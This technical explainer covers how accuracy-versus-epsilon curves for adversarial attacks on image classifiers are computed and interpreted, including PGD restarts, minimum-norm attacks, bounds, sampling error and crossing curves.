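# Accuracy-versus-epsilon curves for adversarial attacks, and how multiple restarts change them

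## What does an accuracy-versus-epsilon curve show?

An accuracy-versus-epsilon curve shows how accurate a classifier remains when an attacker can alter its inputs. The horizontal axis is epsilon (ε), the largest change the attacker may make to any one input. The vertical axis is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every change of size ε or smaller. Most published curves describe image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture's pixel values and return a label such as "panda" or "truck".

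An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after using barely visible changes to make correctly classified photographs misclassified. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows a picture of a panda and a copy that looks identical to the human eye but gets a different label from the network. The weakness was known before deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on it back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got spam past linear filters by changing a few words.

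Optimised changes to an input can lower accuracy far more than larger random noise does. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits whose pixel values ran from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Optimised changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, call such changes "intentionally worst-case perturbations", and the curve plots accuracy in this worst case. Random testing is unlikely to find it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

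### The size of a change and the attacker's knowledge

Write x for the original input, x′ for the altered one and δ = x′ − x for the change, which is a list of numbers, one for each pixel value. Researchers usually measure the size of δ with one of the ℓp norms:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, Σ |δᵢ|.
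- ℓ0 is the number of values that changed at all.

ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, but the literature treats it as one. The choice of norm matters because each permits a different kind of tampering. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) explains that an ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker alter every pixel, but each only by up to the permitted amount. An ℓ0 limit restricts how many pixels change, but not how much each changes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the ℓ2 distance can stay small when many pixels each change a little.

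An ε is therefore meaningless without its norm. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour pictures, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 0.031 gives a change of size 0.031 in ℓ∞, about 1.7 in ℓ2 and about 95 in ℓ1. At the same ε, the changes allowed under ℓ∞ include all those allowed under ℓ2, which include all those allowed under ℓ1, so robust accuracy under ℓ∞ can never exceed robust accuracy under ℓ2 or ℓ1.

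The 0.031 in that calculation is 8/255, the value of ε readers will see most often. Digital images commonly store each colour value as an eight-bit whole number from 0 to 255, and many researchers rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 8 on the original scale, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Some authors keep the original scale and write ε = 8.

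The standard attacker in this literature is a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the model, including its architecture, its trained parameters and any defence built into it. This attacker can compute exactly how the model's output responds to a small change in each pixel value. Carlini and colleagues justify assuming this much knowledge with Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands attackers who know less, but the converse is not always true.

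### The definition, with ten inputs

For each test input xᵢ there is some smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. Call its size the distance d*(xᵢ). An input that the classifier already gets wrong needs no change at all, so its distance is 0. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the curve as the share of inputs whose distance is larger than ε:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,d^{*}(x_i) > \varepsilon\,\right]$$

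Here N is the number of inputs, and the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula matches the description of robust accuracy above, since a classifier is right under every change up to ε exactly when the smallest harmful change is larger than ε.

Statisticians call this kind of function a survival function. ρ(ε) is the share of inputs still classified correctly when the attacker has a budget of ε, much as a medical trial might plot the share of patients still alive after t years. At ε = 0 the attacker cannot change the input, so the curve starts at clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered inputs. As ε grows, the curve can only stay level or fall, because every change allowed at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one.

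If ten inputs have ℓ∞ distances of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 20, in units of 1/255, the curve starts at 90% because the classifier already gets the input at distance 0 wrong. At ε = 4/255, the inputs at distances 1, 2 and 3 are also misclassified, and accuracy is 60%. Accuracy falls to 30% at 8/255, where only the inputs at 9, 12 and 20 are still classified correctly, and to 10% at 16/255, where only the input at 20 is. The curve drops ten points at each distance and is flat in between, reaching zero at 20/255. With thousands of inputs, the steps are too small to see and the curve looks smooth.

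The area under a survival function equals the mean, so the area under this curve is the mean distance, 6.5/255. Carlini and colleagues list the mean or median distance as a common definition of robustness. But the mean alone doesn't show how the distances are distributed. In the example, the single input at 20/255 supplies almost a third of the total.

All of this holds only if the correct label stays the same within ε. If a change is big enough to turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8, a model that answers "8" is correct, but the formula still counts an error. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) acknowledges that the ℓp norms only roughly approximate what people perceive.

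Göpfert and colleagues proposed the name "robustness curve". Biggio and Roli write "security evaluation curve", Scionis and colleagues write "robustness–perturbation curve", and Šircelj and Skočaj use "accuracy-perturbation curve" in the title of their paper, *Accuracy-perturbation Curves for Evaluation of Adversarial Attack and Defence Methods*. The word "strength" causes confusion because a plot of accuracy against "strength" may show either of two things. For Biggio and Roli, the strength of an attack can be the amount of perturbation, which is ε. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, reserve "attack strength" for the number of iterations or model queries and draw a separate curve for it.

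### How an attack searches: PGD and restarts

Szegedy and colleagues posed the search for the smallest harmful change to an input as an optimisation problem and noted that solving it exactly is hard in general. Researchers therefore run an attack, which is a search procedure, and count the inputs for which it finds a harmful change. Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest harmful change. Other attacks fix ε in advance and search for any harmful change no larger than ε. The best known of these is projected gradient descent (PGD).

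Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD with random starting points their main tool for both attack and training. The attacker wants to maximise the model's loss L, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label y. For an ℓ∞ limit, with pixel values between 0 and 1, each step is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y))\big)\Big)$$

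where θ stands for the model's parameters and x⁽ᵗ⁾ for the altered image after t steps. The parts work as follows:

- The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel value, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that value goes up.
- The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so that every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount.
- The step size α is that amount.
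- The projection Πε returns to the permitted region anything that has left it. For ℓ∞ this means resetting each value to the nearest point between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε, where xᵢ is the original value.
- The clipping keeps the result a valid image, with no value below 0 or above 1.

The attacker picks a random starting point x⁽⁰⁾ by shifting each pixel value by an independent amount drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε, then clips the result if necessary.

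Two examples on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2, illustrate the last two operations, projection and clipping. Suppose a pixel's original value is 100, its current value is 107, and the gradient is positive. The step raises it to 109, and projection brings it back to 108, the upper limit of the permitted interval. Now suppose the original value is 250 and the current value is 255. A positive step raises it to 257, which projection leaves unchanged because it is within 8 of 250. Clipping then lowers it to 255, the maximum pixel value.

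Mądry and colleagues used these settings on CIFAR-10, with 7 steps during training and 20 in their hardest test. Seven steps of 2 can move a value at most 14 units, slightly less than the 16-unit width of its interval. Twenty steps are enough to cross the interval twice.

PGD climbs from wherever it starts, and it can end on a local peak of the loss at which the model still answers correctly. A restart is one more run of the attack on the same input from a new random starting point inside the permitted region. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) gives the purpose as finding the worst adversary in the region around each image, which is why the input counts as broken if any of the runs breaks it. (Authors differ on whether "20 restarts" means twenty runs in all or twenty after the first.)

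A "bounded" attack with multiple restarts has two limits. Every run can change the image by at most ε, and the number of runs is finite, so the attacker explores only part of the region that ε allows. Raising ε makes the attacker's task easier by allowing larger changes, while adding restarts makes the search of the same region more thorough.

Papers often describe attack effort as PGD-k×r, with k steps and r restarts, but this does not always give the full number of runs. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026), "PGD-10×5" includes five restarts at each of two step sizes, for ten PGD runs in total, plus a one-step attack. Not every attack restarts from a uniformly random point in the ε-region. The minimum-norm attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) has no fixed ε, and it draws new starting points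 at half the distance from the original input to the best adversarial example so far.

The any-run rule also works only if the classifier gives the same answer each time it receives the same image. If the model adds fresh random noise each time it runs, enough repetitions will produce an error or a rejection even on an unaltered image, so restarts lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the search. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* addresses this by keeping the set of noise vectors fixed for each attack.

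### Upper and lower bounds

Anyone can verify a successful attack by running the model on the altered image, checking the label and measuring the change. When an attack fails, either no harmful change exists within ε or the search missed one. The distance d(x) that an attack reports for an input is therefore at least as large as the true distance d*(x), and a curve built from reported distances can never lie below the true one. This makes measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a given attack failed to break, an upper bound on true robust accuracy for the same inputs.

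Some methods can prove that no change up to ε alters the label of a particular input. The share of inputs with such a proof, called certified accuracy, is by contrast a lower bound on robust accuracy. The methods may fail to prove that a safe input is safe, because the estimates in the proof are too loose or the computation takes too long.

In the ten-input example, the true robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 is 60%. If an attack finds the harmful changes at distances 1 and 2 but misses the one at 3, it gives a figure of 70%. If a proof method succeeds for every input at distance 6 or more but not for the one at 5, it gives 50%. These two results alone show that robust accuracy is between 50% and 70%. More restarts could lower the 70% to 60% but no further, and a better proof method could raise the 50% to 60%.

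In practice the gap is often much wider. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that proof methods mostly needed networks designed with the proof in mind, and that exact verification was often intractable even for networks of modest size. Both bounds also apply only to the tested inputs, and how well those represent other inputs is a question of sampling.

### Error and attack success

Many authors plot robust error, 1 − ρ(ε), instead of accuracy. Göpfert and colleagues call this the robustness curve and define it as the share of inputs for which a harmful change within ε exists. The curve starts at the ordinary error rate and rises. An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so it gives a lower bound on robust error. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) therefore describes its attacks as bounding the true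 curve from below.

Attack success rate is different again. For attacks that aim at any wrong label, Dong and colleagues compute it only over inputs that the classifier got right to begin with, so it starts at zero however inaccurate the model is. For an ideal attack it equals 1 − ρ(ε)/ρ(0). The ten inputs give these values:

| ε (units of 1/255) | Robust accuracy | Robust error | Attack success rate |
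|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 40% | 33% |
| 8 | 30% | 70% | 67% |
| 16 | 10% | 90% | 89% |

On a plot of attack success against epsilon, a better search for adversarial examples moves the curve up. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares two designs of image model by attack success at a range of budgets, and reports that PGD with three random starting points per input raised the success rates. On an accuracy plot, the same result would appear as a drop.

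## How is the curve computed?

Researchers compute the curve in one of two ways. They can run a fixed-ε attack, such as PGD, at several values of ε, which gives the curve only at those values. Or they can run a minimum-norm attack once on each image and record the size of the smallest change it finds that makes the model misclassify the image. Sorting those sizes gives the whole curve.

### Attacking at each point of a grid

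The first route takes five steps:

1. Choose a norm, N test images and a grid of budgets ε₁ < ε₂ < … < ε_K.
2. Run the classifier on the unaltered images to get the clean accuracy, where the curve starts.
3. Attack each correctly labelled image at ε₁, and set aside the images that the attack breaks.
4. Attack the remaining images at ε₂, and continue up the grid in the same way.
5. At each ε, plot the share of the N images that no attack has broken so far.

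The attack's step size has to change with ε. Mądry and colleagues used 20 steps of 2/255 at ε = 8/255, but the same steps would work badly at much smaller or larger ε. At ε = 1/255, the permitted interval for each pixel value is only 2/255 wide, so every step lands at one end of it and the attack never tests the values in between. At ε = 64/255, the 20 steps add up to only 40/255, so a value that starts at its original level cannot reach the limit. The attack would then be too weak at large ε, so the right-hand end of the curve would be too high.

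The usual remedy is to make the step a fixed fraction of ε. The appendix to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, by Dong, Fu and colleagues, gives a step size of 0.15ε for most of their experiments with the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start. They take 20 steps in white-box attacks, for a total of 3ε, which is 1.5 times the width of the permitted interval at any ε. They take 10 steps in transfer attacks, where the attacker computes the change on a substitute model and then tries it on the target.

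No single fraction of ε is the best step size in every case. For *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein tried six fractions between ε and ε/75 and settled on ε/10 for ℓ∞, ε/4 for ℓ2 and ε/2 for ℓ1. On one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, increasing the PGD step from ε/10 to ε/2 lowered the measured accuracy from 12.9% to 2.5%. (Croce and Hein had first divided the network's outputs by a million, because PGD hardly worked on the original scale.) In *PDPGD*, Matyasko and Chau (2021) chose the step separately at every ε, from seven sizes between ε and ε/100.

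### Carrying successes forward

A larger ε allows every change that a smaller one does, so steps 3 and 4 count an image that breaks at one ε as broken at every larger ε. This avoids attacking the image again and keeps the measured curve from rising as ε grows.

If we don't carry successes forward from smaller values of ε, each value gets an independent attack, and each attack can miss different images. In the ten-input example, the true accuracy is 60% at ε = 4/255 and 40% at 6/255. Suppose the attack at 4/255 misses nothing and gives 60%. A new attack at 6/255 then finds the changes at distances 1 and 5 but misses those at 2, 3 and 6. With the input that the classifier already gets wrong, that makes three errors, so the plotted accuracy rises to 70%. Carrying successes forward adds the inputs at 2 and 3 to the errors and lowers the accuracy to 50%. This is still above the true 40% because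 neither attack found the change at 6.

The mistake appears in published tables. Matyasko and Chau tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with the One Pixel attack, an evolutionary search that changes a limited number of pixels. They report 35.8% accuracy with five pixels and 36.2% with eight. They used 1,000 images, so at least four that the attack had broken with five pixels were counted as correct again with eight. The true eight-pixel accuracy on the 1,000 images cannot be above 35.8%. Accuracy under the same attack also rises on two other CIFAR-10 networks, from 46.2% to 47.7% and from 56.0% to 56.6%. A rise like this reveals the error, but the absence of a rise doesn't prove that successes were carried forward, because a steep enough curve will fall anyway, just by less than it should.

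An attack that succeeds on an image at one epsilon also counts as a success at every larger epsilon. A success at 8/255 counts at 4/255 only if the perturbation the attack found measures 4/255 or less, so it is worth recording the actual size of each successful perturbation as well as the budget.

### Binary search on ε

Dong and colleagues run a binary search on each image for the smallest ε at which the fixed-ε attack succeeds, rather than testing all images on a shared grid of ε values. For example, if an image's smallest harmful change is 5/255 and the search starts with the range from 0 to 16/255, an ideal attack succeeds at 8/255, fails at 4/255, then succeeds at 6/255 and at 5/255. These four attacks narrow the answer to between 4/255 and 5/255, and ten would narrow it to a window 1/64 as wide. With 20 steps per attack, ten attacks use 400 queries per image, counting the forward and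 backward pass in each step as one query each.

The weakness of this method is that after an attack fails, the search never tries a smaller epsilon. Suppose an image can be misclassified at 5/255, but the attack at 8/255 fails to find the misclassification. The search then moves up to 12/255, and the recorded distance ends up above 8/255. This is still a valid upper bound on the true distance, but one unlucky run has placed the image much too far to the right on the curve. Running the attack at every grid point would have given it several more chances to find the misclassification.

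For the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), Dong and colleagues run a line search before the binary search. FGSM takes one step of size ε in the direction given by the sign of the gradient at the original image. That direction is the same for every ε, so raising ε moves the image along a straight line. The line can enter and then leave a region where the classifier is wrong, so a binary search alone could miss that region.

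### Recording one distance per image

The curve can be computed from each image's distance, which is the size of the smallest perturbation the attack finds that breaks the image. A minimum-norm attack produces these distances directly, while a fixed-ε attack needs a binary search over ε. The evaluator enters infinity for any image the attack never breaks, sorts the N distances, and lowers the curve by 1/N at each finite one, so the curve can't rise as ε increases.

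A minimum-norm attack has a harder problem than PGD because it must both find a wrong label and keep the change small. Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) takes PGD-like steps inside a region whose radius changes during the run. The radius shrinks towards the size of the smallest successful change so far when the attack succeeds, and grows when it fails. Suppose the smallest change that causes a wrong label has size 5/255 and the radius is 8/255. The attack finds a wrong label, saves the change and shrinks the radius. If the radius drops below 5/255, the attack fails and the radius grows until a wrong label is within reach again. The search therefore moves back and forth across the boundary between the two labels and keeps the smallest successful change it finds.

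In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues applied the same rule to Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They call the result APGD-min. It works like this:

- The starting radius comes from a straight-line estimate of where the label changes. If the correct label leads by 2 points of score, and the lead shrinks at a rate of 100 points per unit of ℓ∞ change, the estimate is 2/100 = 0.02, or about 5/255.
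- After each step the radius shrinks or grows by the FMN rule. The adjustments get smaller as the run goes on, so the radius settles down.
- The step size changes in proportion to the radius. If the radius falls from 8/255 to 6/255, the step also shrinks by a quarter. This is the same idea as setting the step to 0.15ε, except that here ε changes within the run.
- At certain checkpoints the attack halves its step size and goes back to the best adversarial example it has found.

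In their experiments each run has 500 steps, or 1,000 queries, and they record the best distance every ten queries.

Other minimum-norm attacks also seek a wrong label while keeping the change small, but they do it differently. Croce and Hein's attack, FAB, treats the boundary between two labels as locally flat and moves to the nearest point on it, with a bias towards the original image. Whenever it gets a wrong label, it moves a tenth of the way back to the original, so a change of 8/255 becomes 7.2/255, and continues from there. Matyasko and Chau's attack, PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent), minimises a weighted sum of two terms, one for the size of the change and one for how far the image is from a wrong label. It raises the weight on the second term while the label is still correct and lowers it once the label is wrong. An older attack by Carlini and Wagner also balances two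 such terms, but it runs a complete optimisation for every weight it tries, which means nine rounds of up to 10,000 steps with Matyasko and Chau's settings for CIFAR-10.

### What each route costs

One argument for minimum-norm attacks is that a single run replaces separate runs at each value of ε. Croce and Hein timed PGD against FAB, a minimum-norm attack, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 100 restarts, giving both the same number of passes through the network per run. PGD took 31,900 seconds to cover five values of ε under ℓ∞ or ℓ2, and FAB took 12,093 seconds for the whole curve.

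Croce and Hein acknowledge that PGD would have been faster if they had carried successes forward from one ε to the next. Matyasko and Chau did this when timing PGD, and their results suggest that it removes most of the difference in speed under ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, PGD took 12,267 seconds for five values of ε under ℓ∞, and PDPGD took 12,060. On Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of a large collection of photographs, PGD was faster under ℓ∞, at 32,671 seconds against 38,719. PDPGD was still clearly faster there under ℓ1 and ℓ0, at 30,586 seconds against 53,858.

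In their results, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 89.4%, which PGD reduces to 55.5%, 37.4%, 22.0%, 12.3% and 6.1% at its five values of ε. Attacking every correctly classified image at all five values takes 447 attacks per 100 test images. If each image is removed after the first successful attack, the total falls to 89.4 + 55.5 + 37.4 + 22.0 + 12.3, or about 217. The reduction is smaller for a robust model, because its images stay in the test for longer. Adding values of ε always requires some extra computation with this method, but not with a minimum-norm attack.

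Tuning the attacks adds to the computation. Matyasko and Chau chose PGD's step size from seven values and its loss from two functions, so there were up to 14 combinations to try at each ε. For PDPGD, they chose one of three learning rates for the whole curve.

### Which route gives the lower curve

Matyasko and Chau's comparison only partly supports the expectation that a fixed-ε attack does best at its own ε, where it uses all its computation. They attacked three networks per dataset, each at five values of ε. One of the three had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training, meaning they were trained on attacked images. The table gives the average measured accuracy, where lower means a stronger attack. Both attacks had 100 restarts on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 10 on Restricted ImageNet.

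| Norm | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PDPGD | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, PDPGD | Restricted ImageNet, PGD | Restricted ImageNet, PDPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 56.2% | 55.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% | 27.4% | 27.5% |
| ℓ2 | 45.7% | 33.1% | 36.9% | 35.9% | 32.7% | 31.2% |
| ℓ1 | 58.6% | 32.2% | 26.5% | 18.4% | 58.9% | 35.2% |
| ℓ0 | 56.1% | 40.6% | 35.2% | 25.0% | 46.6% | 28.8% |

Under ℓ∞, PGD and PDPGD are within about a point of each other. The gaps are large under ℓ1 and ℓ0, where PGD is already a weaker attack, and under ℓ2 on MNIST. Most of that last gap comes from one network trained against ℓ∞ attacks. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, its measured accuracy was 51.1% under PGD and 0.2% under PDPGD.

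The averages also hide how the gap varies with ε. On the CIFAR-10 network that had trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the two curves are:

| ε (units of 1/255) | PGD, 100 restarts | PDPGD, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| 4 | 48.9% | 48.5% |
| 6 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 23.6% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 14.0% | 13.2% |

The attacks give the same accuracy at 2/255 and differ by one percentage point at 8/255. PGD can also be the stronger attack. On one Restricted ImageNet network at 4/255, it reduced accuracy to 39.1%, while PDPGD reduced it to 41.2%.

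These results come from work introducing a new attack, and plain PGD is no longer the strongest fixed-ε attack. Scionis and colleagues compared their own combinations of minimum-norm attacks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks usually run at a single ε. They used the customary ε for each dataset and norm, and tested 13 networks not used to design the combinations. With 12,000 queries, the minimum-norm combinations did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 networks under ℓ2, 10 under ℓ1 and 5 under ℓ∞. Under ℓ∞, accuracy measured with AutoAttack was 0.2 points lower on average, so a good fixed-ε attack still has a slight edge there at the ε it targets.

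Minimum-norm attacks can also be weak. DeepFool, an early example, stops as soon as it finds a wrong label and doesn't try to shrink the change afterwards. In Matyasko and Chau's tests, it took 13 seconds on CIFAR-10, but average measured accuracy under its ℓ∞ attack was 40.6%, almost ten points higher than under PDPGD.

The safest course is to run both PGD and a minimum-norm attack and record, for each image, the smallest distance at which any attack succeeds. If PGD breaks an image at 8/255 and the minimum-norm attack reports a distance of 9/255, the evaluator records 8/255. The resulting curve is at least as low at every epsilon as the curve from either attack alone.

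### What lies between grid points

A grid measures accuracy only at the values of ε it includes. Authors often estimate the rest of the curve by joining the points with straight lines, as Scionis and colleagues did to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve from ten values of ε. These lines can fall below the true curve. In the ten-input example, true accuracy is 60% at 4/255 and 30% at 8/255. A straight line between those points gives 53% at 4.9/255, but true accuracy there is still 60% because the next input doesn't break until 5/255.

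Drawing steps instead of lines avoids the problem. If the measured accuracy at one grid point is 60%, true accuracy on those images can't be above 60% at any larger ε, so holding the curve at 60% until the next grid point keeps it an upper bound. This isn't necessary for a minimum-norm curve, because every step in it comes from a measured distance.

Placing the grid points where the curve is falling also helps. Croce and Hein chose five values of ε per network so that accuracy ran from near its clean level to near zero, and Matyasko and Chau reused them. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the values ranged from 1/255 to 3/255 for the ordinary network and from 2/255 to 10/255 for the adversarially trained ones. Scionis and colleagues placed nine of their ten AutoAttack points at percentiles of the distances that their minimum-norm attacks had found, which puts more points where the curve is steep.

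### Sampling error

The attack is only one source of error. The other is the choice of test images. If a share p of N randomly chosen images survives the attack, the standard error of that share is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With 1,000 images and a measured accuracy of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/1000) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side, from roughly 47% to 53%. At an accuracy of 10% or 90%, the interval narrows to about ±2 points. At 50% accuracy, it is ±1 point with 10,000 images, the whole CIFAR-10 test set, and more than ±4 points with 500 images.

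Most of the results in this section use 1,000 images or fewer. Croce and Hein used 500 for their ℓ2 tests and for Restricted ImageNet. Dong and colleagues used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, but only 1,000 from ImageNet. Clean accuracy takes little compute to measure on every image, so comparing it between the sample and the full test set is a quick way to check how typical the sample is. Matyasko and Chau's ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores 88.4% on the full test set and 89.4% on the 1,000 images they attacked, so their sample is slightly easier than average for that network.

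The same images supply every point on the curve, so the errors at different values of ε are not independent. A sample with too many easy images tends to raise the whole curve, and the curve's smoothness is not evidence that it is precise. The ±3-point margin applies to only one value of ε at a time. With 1,000 images, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band of about ±4.3 points that contains the entire curve with 95% confidence.

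Comparisons between two attacks on the same images are much more precise than this suggests. In the table above, accuracy at 8/255 is one point lower under PDPGD than under PGD, a difference of ten images out of 1,000. If PDPGD broke every image that PGD broke and ten more, the standard error of the difference is only about 0.3 points. If instead PDPGD alone broke 30 images and PGD alone broke 20, the standard error is 0.7 points, and the advantage could be luck. Extra restarts of an attack can only add to the broken images, so any drop in accuracy they cause is certain for the images tested. The sampling uncertainty is in how large the drop would be on other images.

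If an attack misses harmful changes to the images, the measured accuracy is too high. Testing on more images, even 10,000, makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error.

### What authors need to report

Two people can attack the same network with the same method and draw different curves, so a reader needs to know at least these choices:

- The norm, and the scale of the pixel values.
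- The grid, or the fact that the curve comes from one distance per image. For a grid, the authors should mark the points they measured, and say how they joined them and whether they carried successes forward.
- The range of the axis. A curve that stops at 8/255 leaves open whether accuracy would go on to reach zero, which matters for judging the attack.
- The number of images and how the authors chose them.
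- The step rule, with the number of steps and restarts. "PGD with 20 steps" could mean steps of 2/255 at every ε or steps of 0.15ε, and away from 8/255 or so those are very different attacks.

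## Why can a result at a single epsilon mislead?

A result at a single epsilon gives the height of the curve at one point, and a model that is ahead there can be behind elsewhere. Call the classifier from the ten-input example A. Suppose another classifier, B, has distances of 0, 0, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8 on the same inputs, again in units of 1/255. Their robust accuracies are:

| ε (units of 1/255) | A | B |
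|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% |
| 4 | 60% | 80% |
| 6 | 40% | 40% |
| 8 | 30% | 0% |
| 16 | 10% | 0% |

B is 20 points ahead of A at 4/255 and 30 points behind at 8/255. The curves cross because A's distances are spread out while B's are bunched together. Someone who tests at only one epsilon will therefore prefer B at 4/255 but A at 8/255, even though both measurements are correct.

Testing at a few more values of ε can also mislead. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite sets of ε values with no value in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier has the lower error at every ε in the first set and the other has the lower error at every ε in the second. In their construction, each input is a single number, and two classifiers, L and R, switch from label 0 to label 1 at −4 and +4 respectively. Every input with label 0 lies to the left of −4 and every input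 with label 1 lies to the right of +4, so both classifiers are perfect on unaltered inputs. An input at −4.5 is 0.5 away from L's boundary but 8.5 away from R's, so for ε up to 4 only L can get it wrong. The inputs with label 0 therefore determine L's curve and the inputs with label 1 determine R's, so we can shape the two curves independently.

Place one input at distance 0.5 from L's boundary and two at 2.5. Then place two at distance 1.5 from R's boundary and two at 3.5. Out of seven inputs, the errors are:

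| ε | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |

R is better at 1 and 3, and L is better at 2 and 4. Nobody trains a network to behave like this, and the theorem shows only that the curves can cross. Experiments are needed to find out how often the curves of real networks do.

### Crossings between trained networks

Risse and colleagues compared five small convolutional networks on the full CIFAR-10 test set. One was trained normally and another with adversarial training. KW, named after Wong and Kolter, was trained with a loss that comes with a proof of robustness. MMR + AT combines adversarial training with a term that pushes the decision boundary away from the training images, and MMR-UNIV pushes the boundary away in both ℓ∞ and ℓ1. The table shows robust error under ℓ∞, so lower is better.

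| Training method | Error at 1/255 | Error at 4/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| KW | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| MMR + AT | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| MMR-UNIV | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training has the lowest error at 1/255, KW has the lowest at 4/255, and at 8/255 adversarial training has the highest of the four robust methods. It ranks last by only one percentage point (0.92 against 0.91), which deserves little weight. But the 19-point gap between adversarial training and KW at 8/255 is too large to be sampling error, which is about one point on 10,000 images. The errors come from PGD with a software library's default settings, and a stronger attack could raise them. To undo KW's lead at 4/255, though, it would have to raise KW's error by at least 11 points more than it raises the adversarially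 trained network's.

Dong and colleagues report that the accuracy curves for ordinary PGD adversarial training and TRADES cross. TRADES, a variant that trains the network to give similar outputs on clean and attacked images, is more accurate under ℓ∞ at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255) but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). Changes of 38/255 can alter what many CIFAR-10 images show, which limits how much the crossing matters.

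There is a more relevant one in their results at smaller ε. They list each model's median distance, which is the ε at which its curve falls to 50%, next to its accuracy at 8/255. Under the basic iterative method, a network with provable-loss training has a median of 0.016, and RSE, a defence that averages predictions over random noise, has a median of 0.018. RSE is therefore ahead at around 4.5/255. At 8/255 it is behind, with 23.5% against 34.3%. (RSE's randomness also makes it harder to attack, so its true curve may be lower.)

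The choice of norm can also create or remove a crossing. For a linear classifier with weights w and offset b, the ℓ∞ distance from an input to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁, and the ℓ2 distance is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂. Switching from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 therefore multiplies every distance by ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which Göpfert and colleagues showed stretches the curve horizontally but keeps its shape. The factor is 1 for a classifier that uses only one pixel value and about 55 for one that gives all 3,072 CIFAR-10 values equal weight. Two curves that stretch by such different amounts can easily cross in one norm and not in the other. For neural networks, switching norms can also change the curve's shape.

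Despite this, Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 adversarial robustness papers from NeurIPS 2019, ICLR 2020 and ICML 2020, three major machine learning conferences, gave results at only one ε. Five gave results at a few values, and five over a wide range.

### Fitting to the training epsilon

Adversarial training usually generates its attacks at one fixed ε. If that ε is 4/255, the training loss does not directly reward correct predictions at 5/255, so the network can do well in training by moving its decision boundary just beyond 4/255 from the inputs. Many inputs then end up slightly farther from the boundary than the training ε, like those of classifier B in the first example. The curve stays high up to that distance and falls steeply after it, so a test only at the training ε misses the drop and makes the model look more robust than it is.

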